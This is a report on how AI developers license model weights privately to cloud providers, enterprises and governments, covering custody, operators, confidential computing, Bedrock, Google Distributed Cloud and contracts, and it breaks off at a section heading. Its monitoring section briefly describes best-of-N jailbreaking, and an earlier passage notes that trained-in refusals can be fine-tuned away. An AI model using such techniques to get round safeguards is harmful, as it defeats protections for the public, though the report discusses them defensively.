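# Licensing AI model weights to cloud providers, enterprises and governments

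## What it means to hand over weights without publishing them

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer (the company that trained the model) can keep the weights to itself and answer customers' requests over the internet, publish the weights for anyone to download, or pass them to chosen parties under contract. The third option can be called private weight licensing, and it covers arrangements in which a selected party receives or hosts a copy of the weights that is not available to the public. For example, Amazon serves Anthropic's Claude models from Amazon's own infrastructure, and Google lets companies and government agencies run its Gemini models in data centres that Google does not own.

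### Holding a copy and sending a prompt

NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes weights as numerical values that encode what a model has learned from its training examples. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI (2020) licensed to Microsoft, has 175 billion of them. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, they take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Copying a model is therefore very easy compared with training it, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

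Running the copy is harder, because the weights do nothing without code that implements the model's architecture, processors with enough fast memory to hold them, and serving software that receives requests and returns answers. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, pointed out that consumer hardware is unlikely to support large models, so people who are allowed to download one may be unable to run it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that serving and fine-tuning (further training on new data) the largest models that anyone can download today takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. These requirements do little to reduce that risk in private licensing, because the typical licensee is a cloud company, a large enterprise or a government that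 has such resources.

The weights are also only part of what a customer normally uses. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish the model, which is the trained network, from the system built around it, which includes an interface, data pipelines and safety filters. Handing over the weights transfers only the model. The filters that screen requests, the logs, the account checks and the staff who review suspicious use are part of the system, so the recipient has them only if someone provides them separately. Refusals that the developer trained into the model transfer with it, but a recipient who can alter the weights can often train them out.

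A customer who sends a prompt to the developer's copy of a model gets only an answer back. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can monitor this usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. The holder can fine-tune it, compress it for cheaper machines, remove its safety mechanisms or pass it on, possibly without the developer knowing. NTIA notes that the holder can also use the model without sharing any data with the developer, which is important in healthcare and finance.

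Both of those accounts concern published weights. Under a private contract the loss is often less complete, and how much less depends on the arrangement.

### Custody, operation and sight of the weights

Three questions distinguish these arrangements better than product names do. The first is who has custody of the hardware, meaning physical possession of the machines or media that hold a copy of the weights. The second is who the operator is, meaning who runs the serving software and installs updates. The third is who can read the weights unencrypted.

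Custody matters because someone with physical access to the machine can try attacks that are impossible from a distance. The operator decides which version runs, what gets logged and whether the filters stay on. The third power, reading the weights, is the least familiar. Weights can be stored encrypted, but a processor has to decrypt them to compute with them, and on an ordinary server an administrator can then copy them out of memory. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that isolate code and data from the machine's owner during use, is meant to prevent this. Hurel and colleagues, who write about outside testers, treat permission to read weights and permission to change them as separate grants. The separation means little for a party with its own hardware, because if it can read the weights, it can copy them and change the copy.

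| Arrangement | Custody of the hardware | Operator | Who can read the weights unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented data centre run by the developer | Cloud or data-centre company | Developer | Developer; the landlord too, unless the hardware shuts it out |
| Partner-operated cloud service | Cloud company | Cloud company | The cloud company's serving software, and its staff unless the design shuts them out |
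| Sealed appliance on a customer's site | Customer, or a hosting firm acting for it | Developer or its partner, through managed software | By design, no person; only isolated software inside the appliance |
| Air-gapped government installation | Agency or its cleared contractor | Cleared staff of the agency or of a supplier | Whoever administers the machines, unless the installation is also sealed |
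| Licence to copy and modify | Licensee | Licensee | Licensee |

In 2020, OpenAI's own service ran in a rented data centre. Microsoft (2020) described it as an API (an interface through which other software sends requests) hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A copy of the weights was therefore on another company's machines, though few people would call that a licence of the weights.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, now sells Claude through two similarly named services that belong in different categories because different companies operate them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, a page of product documentation, Anthropic operates the service of that name, AWS handles login and billing, and requests may go to machines outside AWS. AWS operates the other service, Claude in Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* says that Anthropic's staff have no access to the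 infrastructure that runs the model there, and AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that AWS deploys each provider's models in accounts the provider cannot access.

So Anthropic has given up both custody and operation of that copy. This doesn't settle whether anyone at AWS could read the weights. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes the software that serves models in Bedrock as giving AWS's operators no technical means of reaching customer data. The services that handle weights also have to prove which software they are running, through a signed report from the hardware. But the central promise concerns customers' prompts and answers, not the developer's weights.

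The clearest example of the sealed appliance is Google Distributed Cloud, a managed system that Google Cloud offers either connected or air-gapped (with no outside network connection), in sizes from a single server to hundreds of racks. Dell, which supplies servers for it, states that the model and data stay encrypted from system memory to the memory of the graphics processors. Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company, announced its own Gemini offer through Google Distributed Cloud in April 2026. Its head, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat, in *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, that the hardware belongs to Cirrascale or to the customer and is "completely outside of Google". The press release that appeared as TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026) describes customers running Gemini in Cirrascale's data centres, although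 "on-premises" ordinarily means in the customer's own facility.

A government installation can be a sealed appliance too. According to *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, thenote.app's summary of Google's announcement, the air-gapped product is already authorised for US Secret and Top Secret missions. An air-gapped installation differs in having no outside connection, so someone has to carry updates in through a controlled transfer, and the developer learns nothing about use unless the agency chooses to tell it.

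### Between hosted access and open publication

The usual scales of model release mostly omit arrangements in which a developer hands over weights without publishing them. Solaiman's scale, which many later ones resemble, has six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. A developer can restrict a download to approved people. Solaiman judged this unreliable as a technical mechanism, since recipients can send the weights to others, but granted that it still creates a barrier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges in its text that companies can give some users limited access to weights, but its table of release options has no entry between fine-tuning through an API and weights that anyone can download.

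A few works do describe ways to share weights without publishing them. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) documents a small family of models. The developer offers the smallest version as open weights and, in select cases, lets organisations run the two larger ones themselves under licence if they pass deployment, security and policy reviews. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes verified-access programmes for frontier models that exceed safety thresholds but have clear scientific value. Only credentialed researchers could download these models, much as biomedical repositories such as the UK Biobank admit only vetted users.

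Adding a step to these scales helps, but it does not capture everything in the table above, because the scales rank releases by what a user can do with the model. A person who calls Claude through Anthropic and one who calls it through Bedrock both have API access, although with Bedrock a second company holds and runs a copy of the model.

Even the loosest private licence differs from publication because the developer knows who received the copies. After a public release, hosting sites can take the files down, but copies that people have already stored or reposted remain, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited, as evidence that legal terms give little practical security once weights are public. The same terms are easier to enforce against a named licensee, because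 the developer knows whom to sue. But a licensee that can read the weights could still break the terms, and a leak from one licensee could eliminate the difference between licensing and publication. Laws that regulate release define it in their own ways, which may not depend on who holds a copy.

### The GPT-3 licence of 2020

GPT-3 is an early and well-known case of the fullest kind of handover. OpenAI launched its API in June 2020, and on 22 September it announced that it would also license the model to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services. Microsoft called the licence exclusive, and OpenAI said API customers would notice no change. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020), a reprint from MIT Technology Review, explained that chosen outsiders could send text to the model and receive its output, but only Microsoft would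 get the underlying code, which it could embed, repurpose and modify as it pleased.

Cai (2020) noted on the technology site Synced that neither company had revealed the details of the agreement. Neither company's announcement mentions weights, and press reports referred to "code". But Microsoft could hardly have run or modified GPT-3 without the weights, so the licence belongs in the bottom row of the table.

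Custody may not have changed at all. By Microsoft's account OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer in Azure and was serving it from Azure, so the weights were very probably on Microsoft's hardware before anyone signed. The licence changed what Microsoft could do with them: it could now operate the model for itself and alter it. Later it went a step further and became a host with customers of its own, when Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models* announced that Azure clients would get direct access to GPT-3. OpenAI's model then had two sellers. (Later contracts govern Microsoft's present rights to OpenAI's models.)

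OpenAI's choice of Microsoft as licensee was deliberate. GeekWire noted that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before the deal. Vice reported that OpenAI declined to share the model's code more widely partly because it believed only large companies could use the model effectively, as Microsoft clearly could.

### Why customers want custody and developers agree

Secrecy is the reason sellers give most often. Hospitals, banks and ministries hold data that they will not, or are not allowed to, send to an AI company. NVIDIA, whose chips run the on-premises version of Gemini, said that regulation, security or data residency rules (on where data may physically be) had kept some public-sector, healthcare and financial customers from using the model at all. Sellers have an interest in exaggerating these needs, but Anthropic's documentation is also evidence of them, because it directs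 some customers away from Anthropic's own service. It sends those who need certain US government security authorisations, or who need AWS to be the only company processing their data, to Bedrock. These customers satisfy the rules by choosing a different operator, without having a machine on their own site.

Other customers need to run the model where there is no usable network, or where a round trip to a distant data centre takes too long. Tse and colleagues list offline use as a main benefit of holding the weights locally, and Dell gives both latency and regulation as reasons to run models locally.

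A customer with its own working copy of a model can keep using it if the developer withdraws the hosted version or closes the customer's account. How well the copy protects the customer again depends on who can read the weights. According to VentureBeat's headline, the Gemini appliance will "vanish when you pull the plug". A customer that needed its supplier's cooperation to restart the model would hold the weights but have little independence.

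A developer's most obvious motive is revenue from buyers it could not otherwise serve. Cirrascale says regulated organisations used to choose between the best models, which meant giving up control over their data, and less capable models that they could control. Google likewise said in its announcement that some organisations had to fall back on open-source models. If that is right, a developer that refuses to hand over its weights may lose these customers to an open-weight competitor rather than win them for its API. The gap in capability is too small to make them wait for a closed model, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

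Partners also provide computing capacity. Microsoft built the machine on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Today Anthropic's own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock draw on separate pools of capacity, so a customer can switch to another when one fails. Partners also help developers reach more customers. Bedrock offers Claude in 27 AWS regions, from Cape Town to São Paulo, to companies that already have AWS accounts and billing. In return, Anthropic gives up some control over its product. New features typically reach Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs itself, on the same day as its own API, but they reach Bedrock when Amazon's release schedule allows.

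## How models are hosted on partner clouds

Claude on AWS is a well-documented example of partner hosting. Customers can use Claude through Bedrock, which AWS operates, or through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. Comparing the two services shows what changes when a developer lets the host run its model.

### From the training cluster to Bedrock

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on several companies' chips. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* lists Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's graphics processors, and notes that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to have cloud partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A finished model may therefore have to move from one cloud company's data centre to another's before customers can use it. Neither Anthropic nor AWS has published how they transfer the files.

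AWS keeps each developer's models in a separate account that the developer can't access. So once Anthropic has delivered a model, it has to ask AWS to inspect, repair or delete the copy.

Bedrock has two endpoints (web addresses to which customers' programs send requests). According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, both lead to Mantle, the serving software, so Mantle's protections cover every model in Bedrock. Two of these protections guard against AWS's own staff. AWS built Mantle without the usual tools for logging in to a server remotely, so an engineer can't copy the weights out of a machine's memory in the ordinary way. Mantle also accepts a software update only after verifying its digital signature.

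Customers cannot access the weight files either. When a customer fine-tunes a model, AWS makes a private copy for that customer. The customer can in effect change the weights without being able to read them, because the copy stays on AWS's hardware.

There is less public evidence on how well AWS protects the weights themselves. AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS aims to give the infrastructure operator no way to access customers' AI data, including model weights. That goal applies to tenants, the companies that rent AWS's machines and load their own models onto them. In Bedrock, the tenant is AWS's own Bedrock team, so protecting Anthropic's weights from that team depends on Mantle's restrictions.

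The layer underneath, Nitro, separates tenants on AWS's machines and has had some outside scrutiny. Conference slides from AWS (2026) list a 2023 independent review of the security claims for Nitro, and a 2026 component whose isolation of virtual machines AWS has verified mathematically. But AWS launched Mantle in 2025, so the 2023 review can't have covered it. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, chief information security officer Amy Herzog credits Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights" but gives no technical details.

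Neither company's public documentation explains how AWS encrypts the stored weights, who holds the keys, how many copies exist, or who at AWS can approve a change to Mantle's code. AWS also doesn't say whether Anthropic checks the signed reports from the services that handle weights or relies on AWS to check them. Anthropic may well have unpublished answers to all of these questions.

### A customer's request on Bedrock

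Suppose a company wants to use Claude Fable 5.1 through Bedrock. Fable and Mythos are Anthropic's most capable models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic limits Mythos to approved partners.

A company can get access to Fable with little effort. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, the company accepts the developer's licence by using a model for the first time. On one of the two endpoints, but not the other, Anthropic also requires a form with the company's name, website, industry and intended use. AWS grants access as soon as the company submits the form, so it serves more as a record than as a screening step.

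The prompt then travels to Mantle over an encrypted connection. AWS checks the customer's credentials and data retention setting, and rejects the request if the customer hasn't agreed to let AWS store and review its prompts. The customer can pay 10 percent more to choose the region where the model must run, or let AWS choose among all available regions. AWS therefore has to keep copies of the weights in several places. When Fable 5 launched, AWS offered it in Virginia and Stockholm.

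Some safeguards act before the customer gets an answer. AWS said at the launch of Fable 5 that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would respond to harmful prompts on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. The software that redirects these prompts presumably runs on AWS's machines, because Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* says Anthropic's staff cannot access the machines that run the model. If so, AWS received some of the safeguards as well as the weights.

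AWS stores each prompt and answer for up to 30 days in the region where the model ran, except for Opus 4.8, for which it keeps nothing. Automated systems search the stored text for abuse. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, people review only traffic that a classifier (software that sorts text into categories) has flagged, but AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS may review any request. Both pages say that AWS does not share the content with the model's developer.

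If AWS suspects abuse, it may email the customer to ask about it, and it may suspend access if the customer has broken the rules or doesn't reply. Anthropic's known powers are less direct. Customers need its approval to send more than 5 million tokens (pieces of words) a minute, and AWS consults Anthropic before exempting anyone from data retention. *Covered Models* says that Anthropic's "enforcement systems continue to apply to all traffic", even for exempted customers, but doesn't explain how they work on machines that Anthropic's staff can't reach. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic can order AWS to suspend a particular customer.

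A model can become unavailable on Bedrock, as Fable 5 did for a time in mid-2026 before Herzog announced its return. For ordinary retirements, AWS sets the date. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* warns that partners' retirement dates can differ from Anthropic's, so a host can keep running a version that the developer has already retired elsewhere.

### The route that Anthropic operates

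With Claude Platform on AWS, AWS checks the customer's login and passes the request to Anthropic. AWS says that Anthropic processes this data "outside the AWS boundary". The machines may still belong to AWS, because the boundary marks who controls them, and Anthropic can control machines it rents from AWS. Anthropic says it uses AWS infrastructure for the service, although it might process requests elsewhere for workspaces (the units customers use to divide their projects) created before 18 September 2026.

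Anthropic and AWS each publish a comparison of the two services. Together with the rest of their documentation, it gives this picture:

| | Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the serving software | AWS | Anthropic |
| Stores prompts sent to Fable | AWS | Anthropic |
| Sets usage limits | AWS, with Anthropic's approval for the highest | Anthropic |
| Releases new features | On AWS's schedule | Usually the same day as Anthropic's own API |
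| Code execution, Agent Skills, Claude Managed Agents | Not available | Available |
| Claude Mythos | Available to verified customers | Not on the list of models |
| AWS's compliance audits | Cover the service | Do not cover the service |

Most of the features Bedrock lacks are services that run around the model. Code execution, for example, lets Claude run programs in an isolated environment that Anthropic manages. Agent Skills, which are packaged instructions for tasks such as producing a spreadsheet, depend on code execution, so Bedrock lacks them too. AWS would need to take over or rebuild this software to offer the full product, and having the weights doesn't help with that.

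Bedrock offers Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 to customers who pass verification, but Anthropic's list for Claude Platform on AWS includes only the Fable models and less capable ones. Anthropic hasn't explained why Mythos is missing from Claude Platform on AWS, which it runs itself, but distrust of AWS can't be the reason, because AWS already hosts Mythos on Bedrock. Bedrock serves Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on only one of its two endpoints.

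### Who looks for misuse

Before Fable, Anthropic couldn't see customers' prompts on Bedrock, and AWS generally didn't store them. Anthropic decided this was too risky for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One technique, best-of-N jailbreaking, sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also consist of requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic therefore requires 30 days of data retention for Fable and Mythos on every platform.

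When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Bedrock customers at first had to choose a setting called provider_data_share, which sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic for storage and human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that data from every earlier Claude model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that AWS had given up its neutrality as a broker and become a "passthrough."

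AWS has since changed the arrangement. Customers now choose a setting called aws_review, under which AWS stores the data and reviews it for misuse, as Anthropic requires. The old setting still exists, but AWS says it no longer causes any content to be shared. AWS has some expertise in this, since its own red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) helped Anthropic improve Fable's safeguards. Anthropic also recommends that customers keep their own activity logs for at least 30 days.

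This division protects customers' privacy, but it makes it harder to detect the kind of pattern that worries Anthropic. AWS sees only the traffic on its own service, and Anthropic doesn't see that traffic at all. If an attacker split a campaign between Bedrock, Google's cloud and Anthropic's API, no single company would hold all the evidence. The companies could still compare findings without exchanging prompts, but whether they do is not public.

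AWS's assurances are clearest about content (prompts and answers), but its terms also cover metadata (information about the requests). In June, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, advised customers to check what metadata AWS might share when they use Anthropic's models. In September, it again advised them to review what content and metadata they were agreeing to transfer.

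Anthropic's contract with customers also allows it more access to their data than it now has on partner clouds. Under the Covered Models clause of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers agree that Anthropic may retain and review their data, including when they use a cloud platform. In the same terms, Anthropic says that its technology gives it no access to customers' content on Bedrock or Google's equivalent. AWS's current practice, rather than the contract, therefore keeps Anthropic from reading prompts on Bedrock, and that practice has already changed once.

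Some large customers object even to AWS storing their data. Until 31 December 2026, the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme lets eligible ones use Fable on Bedrock with no data retention. After that, AWS and Anthropic plan to let customers keep the monitoring data in storage the customers control, under their own encryption keys, while automated systems continue to check it for abuse.

### OpenAI's models and the other clouds

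AWS now hosts OpenAI's models too, and its *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock* advertises the latest GPT and Claude models side by side. The two families run on the same engine, but AWS monitors them differently. It stores every request to Fable, but only classifier-flagged traffic for OpenAI's proprietary models. In both cases it keeps the data for up to 30 days and does not share it with the developer. AWS lists human review only for Fable. Each developer appears to negotiate how closely the host must monitor its model.

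Microsoft operates OpenAI's models on its own cloud and does its own abuse monitoring, an arrangement similar to Bedrock's. Claude on Google's cloud is hosted in a similar way. Anthropic's terms describe Google's Vertex AI service as hosted and managed by Google, and the prompts that Google has to retain for Fable stay in Google's cloud. However, the hardware can differ between clouds, so a developer that moves a model can't count on having the same protections in each. For example, Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, according to elsiejang1.

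Claude on Microsoft's cloud works more like Claude Platform on AWS. Customers find Claude in Microsoft Foundry, the catalogue that also offers OpenAI's models, and Microsoft handles login and billing. But Anthropic runs Claude and processes the prompts, so the exemptions from data storage that Microsoft grants to some users of OpenAI's models don't apply. A customer with a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic must create a separate Azure subscription to use Fable.

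## How models are installed in a company's own data centre

An on-premises installation puts a developer's weights in a building the customer chooses, often on a server the customer owns, whereas a cloud partner keeps them in its own buildings, under its own security staff. Google was the first developer to sell a leading closed model this way. When it announced Gemini for Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) in April 2025, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI supported on-premises use of its latest models, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*.

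The connected version of Google Distributed Cloud runs on the customer's own hardware (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*), and Google manages the software over the internet. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies. Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version on 27 August 2025, and a preview for the connected version opened at about the same time.

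Google named five early customers at the release. Three are technology agencies of the Singapore government: GovTech, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency. The others are the Japanese telecoms company KDDI and Liquid C2, a cloud and security firm. In an endorsement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025), the Home Team agency described what Gemini "will allow" it to do. By April 2026 a customer had described actual use. Junhee Lee, the head of Samsung SDS, said the company was analysing factory sensor data with Gemini to predict breakdowns and check quality. Google published his statement in its own product announcement, and the statement included no figures.

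### Installing a connected server

The customer starts by buying the server. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* lists the exact parts for a Dell machine with eight NVIDIA H200 graphics processors, and the software runs only on this configuration. The machine weighs 113 kilograms and draws up to 11 kilowatts. Its graphics processors have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, roughly three times the size of GPT-3's weights.

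Next, the customer gets a key from Intel for remote attestation (a signed report from the chip that identifies the software it is running). It sends Google this key, the server's service tag and the identifiers of its drives, then runs a program that checks the hardware and passes on the results. A Google technician visits to install the software. The customer can then create an endpoint on its local network, and its programs send prompts there instead of to Google's cloud.

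After that, the customer maintains the hardware and Google manages the software. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which are meant to keep the server's owner from reading the weights. According to Google Cloud's *how it works*, the virtual machines shut down if the server loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes, and they stay down until contact resumes. A bank that installs this version keeps its data in the building, but a long internet outage would still stop the model.

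New models arrive over the same connection. The customer's firewall has to let the server reach Google for management, attestation, model downloads and a "recitation check service", which presumably tests whether an answer reproduces existing text. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says customers can keep all their data on their premises, but the installation instructions don't explain what the recitation check sends to Google. A customer with strict secrecy rules would want to know that.

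Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) warned that installing a model in the preview might fail intermittently, and that customers had to contact Google to disable a project or service.

### Running with no connection

The air-gapped version comes as full racks, rugged appliances for field use, or small test systems. Google cannot switch it off remotely.

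Google keeps control of Gemini by operating it for the customer. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, last modified in April 2026, Gemini is available only as part of a system that Google operates. Google does not license the model to the customer, who may send it prompts but may not download any part of it. A disconnected system can't be operated remotely, so Google's operators presumably work on the customer's site.

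Because Google operates Gemini on GDC, it also installs the updates. Customers who run other GDC software themselves must install each new release within 30 days of Google's notice.

According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*, the system calculates the bill inside the isolated environment, and usage does not appear in Google's usual online console. Customers pay flat rates, one-time fees and a support charge, which is a base fee plus a percentage of the flat rates.

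### Which Gemini the customer gets

Google's on-premises customers can have a much older model than its cloud customers. The documented connected server supports one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 128,000 tokens. In April 2026 Sambi announced that the "latest Gemini Flash models" were available in preview to connected customers with servers built on Blackwell, NVIDIA's newer generation of chips, but gave no version number. By November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* listed features for Gemini 4 Neon on the public cloud.

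The models available to air-gapped customers are harder to determine. SiliconANGLE reported at the 2025 release that the platform offered Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. But Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models*, which covers the air-gapped version, lists no Gemini models, only two embedding models (which turn text into numbers for search and classification). Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview* gives a context window of up to 32,000 tokens for air-gapped models, whereas Google's original April 2025 announcement advertised a million. Google may have updated the product without updating these pages, but either way a buyer can't tell from them which version it would receive.

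### Cirrascale's single server

Cirrascale's April 2026 offer packages Gemini in a Dell server with eight NVIDIA graphics processors. The server can be installed in Cirrascale's data centre or the customer's. In *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, VentureBeat contrasted the offer with Google Distributed Cloud and reported that it places the weights entirely outside Google's infrastructure. But Cirrascale's own press release (2026) describes customers running Gemini "via Google Distributed Cloud".

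The press release is right about the software, since the system that runs Gemini is GDC, and VentureBeat's contrast is mistaken. Cirrascale's head, Dave Driggers, has stressed that Google doesn't own the server or the building, but that is equally true of Google's own connected version, which also runs on a certified Dell server that the customer buys. Cirrascale supplies the machine, the support and extra management software that lets administrators give some users priority, ration tokens by role and spread work over several servers.

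The disconnected form, a single server that belongs to Cirrascale or its customer, is more puzzling because it matches neither of the setups Google describes. Google's documented eight-processor server shuts the model down after half an hour offline, and the air-gapped version of GDC runs on hardware that Google supplies. Cirrascale may be selling a variant that Google hasn't documented publicly, since Sambi endorsed the offer in Cirrascale's press release. The offer went into preview in April, and Cirrascale expected general release in June or July.

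Driggers also told VentureBeat that the weights exist only in volatile memory, so they are erased when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the confidential computing protections, he said, the server shuts down, records the violation, and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

Driggers said the server has to connect to Google briefly, over a private line, to load a new version of the model. Customers who can never allow a connection get a replacement server with the new version, and Cirrascale wipes the old one. If the claim about power were literally true and nothing stayed on disk, a customer would presumably also need one of these procedures after every power cut, which would make the server awkward to use.

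Google's documentation for its own eight-processor server suggests a more ordinary explanation. Six of its drives, totalling about 92 terabytes, store data for the virtual machines that serve the model. An encrypted copy of the weights could remain on drives like these after the readable copy in memory disappears. Google's air-gapped terms also require customers to guard any storage media that hold its models, so Google evidently expects some installations to keep weights on disk. Neither document covers Cirrascale's server specifically, and Driggers's account is the only public evidence of what that server stores.

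### What it costs

Google publishes a price for the connected platform but not for Gemini on it. The platform starts at $35 a month per vCPU (a share of a processor), with a minimum of 96 vCPUs per site, which comes to $3,360 a month. A five-year commitment reduces this to $1,344. The customer also has to buy the server. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API pricing* refers preview customers to their account managers for the price of Gemini.

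The air-gapped version costs far more. In 2025 Google Cloud quoted a starting price of $300,000 a month for an evaluation configuration, and it now gives prices only on request.

Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) describes a single licence per server with no limit on use, so a company that keeps the machine busy pays less for each answer. Cirrascale also offers a flat price per server, or charges by user or by token. Its smallest commitment is one whole server, which it never shares between customers. Driggers said that a private installation on Google's own TPU chips requires "a gigantic footprint", so the single server could make on-premises Gemini affordable for smaller organisations, but Cirrascale gave no figures.

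### Licences that hand over readable weights

Cohere, a Canadian developer, and Mistral, a French one, have long sold models for customers to run on their own servers. Some of these licences work differently from Google's because the weights are already public. When Mistral released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, anyone could download it for research, but a company that wanted to run it commercially on its own machines had to buy a licence. Cohere released Command A in March 2025 on similar terms, free for non-commercial use only. In such cases the customer pays for permission and support, and the developer doesn't need to keep the weights secret.

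Both companies have also supplied models privately. If the customer runs such a model on ordinary servers, the customer's administrators can copy the weights. An employee of a Mistral customer demonstrated this in January 2024 by leaking one of Mistral's models.

Readable weights give the customer several advantages over a sealed Gemini server. The customer can choose its own hardware, keep the model running without contacting the supplier, and stay on a version it has already tested. If the contract allows, it can also fine-tune the model however it likes. The developer has to rely on the contract to prevent copying and misuse, because nothing in the machine prevents them.

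### Apple and Google

Apple's arrangement with Google is hard to classify, because Apple runs some of the models and Google hosts the largest. In January, the companies jointly announced a multi-year collaboration to base the next Apple Foundation Models on Gemini (Google, 2026). The models, which power Siri and other features, would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute. That system handles requests too complex for a phone, and at the time it ran only on Apple's own servers.

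Apple and Google gave no technical or financial details of their Gemini deal. According to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, Bloomberg reported that Apple would pay $1 billion a year for access to a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, modified to run on Apple's servers. The Financial Times reported that the deal was a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence.

By March, Apple had asked Google to look into running a future Siri in Google's data centres, according to a report in The Information summarised in MacRumors' *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers* (2026). Apple was using only about 10 percent of its Private Cloud Compute capacity on average, but a better Siri could increase demand sharply. In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that new workloads would run on Google Cloud, the system's first use of another company's data centres.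 The Next Web (2026) reported that a 1.2-trillion-parameter model runs there on NVIDIA Blackwell chips, while Apple's own servers handle moderately complex requests and the device handles simple ones.

Apple runs Gemini-based models on servers it controls, but the largest runs on Google's servers. Charlton (2026) reported in *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* that Apple and Google developed the models together and that Apple adapted them for its devices and Private Cloud Compute. It is unclear how much of Gemini the smaller models contain. Apple says only that it used "the technologies behind" Gemini, which could mean that it started from Gemini's weights or trained its own models on Gemini's answers.

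For the largest model, the usual security problem is reversed. Google has custody of the hardware, so it has little reason to fear that the host will steal the weights, but Apple needs to keep Google from reading its users' requests. Apple says that the privacy commitments of Private Cloud Compute also apply in Google's data centres. According to *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, Apple executives told reporters that Siri doesn't use the model infrastructure that serves Google's own customers.

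### When an open-weight model makes more sense

Chirag Dekate, an analyst at Gartner, told TechTarget in 2025 that many clients were using or evaluating open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek, and that "nothing's wrong with that". But he thought these models lacked the safety guardrails and liability protection that large companies want, and the capabilities of the best closed models. Google's GDC can also run open-weight models, but Google disclaims liability for them in its air-gapped terms.

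The capability argument for a closed model is weaker if its on-premises version is old. The best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a company offered Gemini 2.5 Flash in late 2026 might well get better results from a recent open-weight model. It would have to test both on its own work. Devin Dickerson, an analyst at Forrester Research, argued in the same article that connecting a model to a company's data and systems matters far more than which model the company picks.

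An open-weight model is also the safer choice for a company that must keep working through a long network failure or a dispute with its supplier. It suits a company that wants to alter the weights or use servers it already has. The company has to secure, update and monitor the system itself or pay someone else to do it. Gemini is easier to justify when a company lacks the staff for this work and the company's tests show that the available version outperforms open-weight models.

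## What the contracts permit and require

Companies rarely publish the contracts under which they license weights. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models is the best-documented example, but the public has only the two companies' summaries of it.

### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

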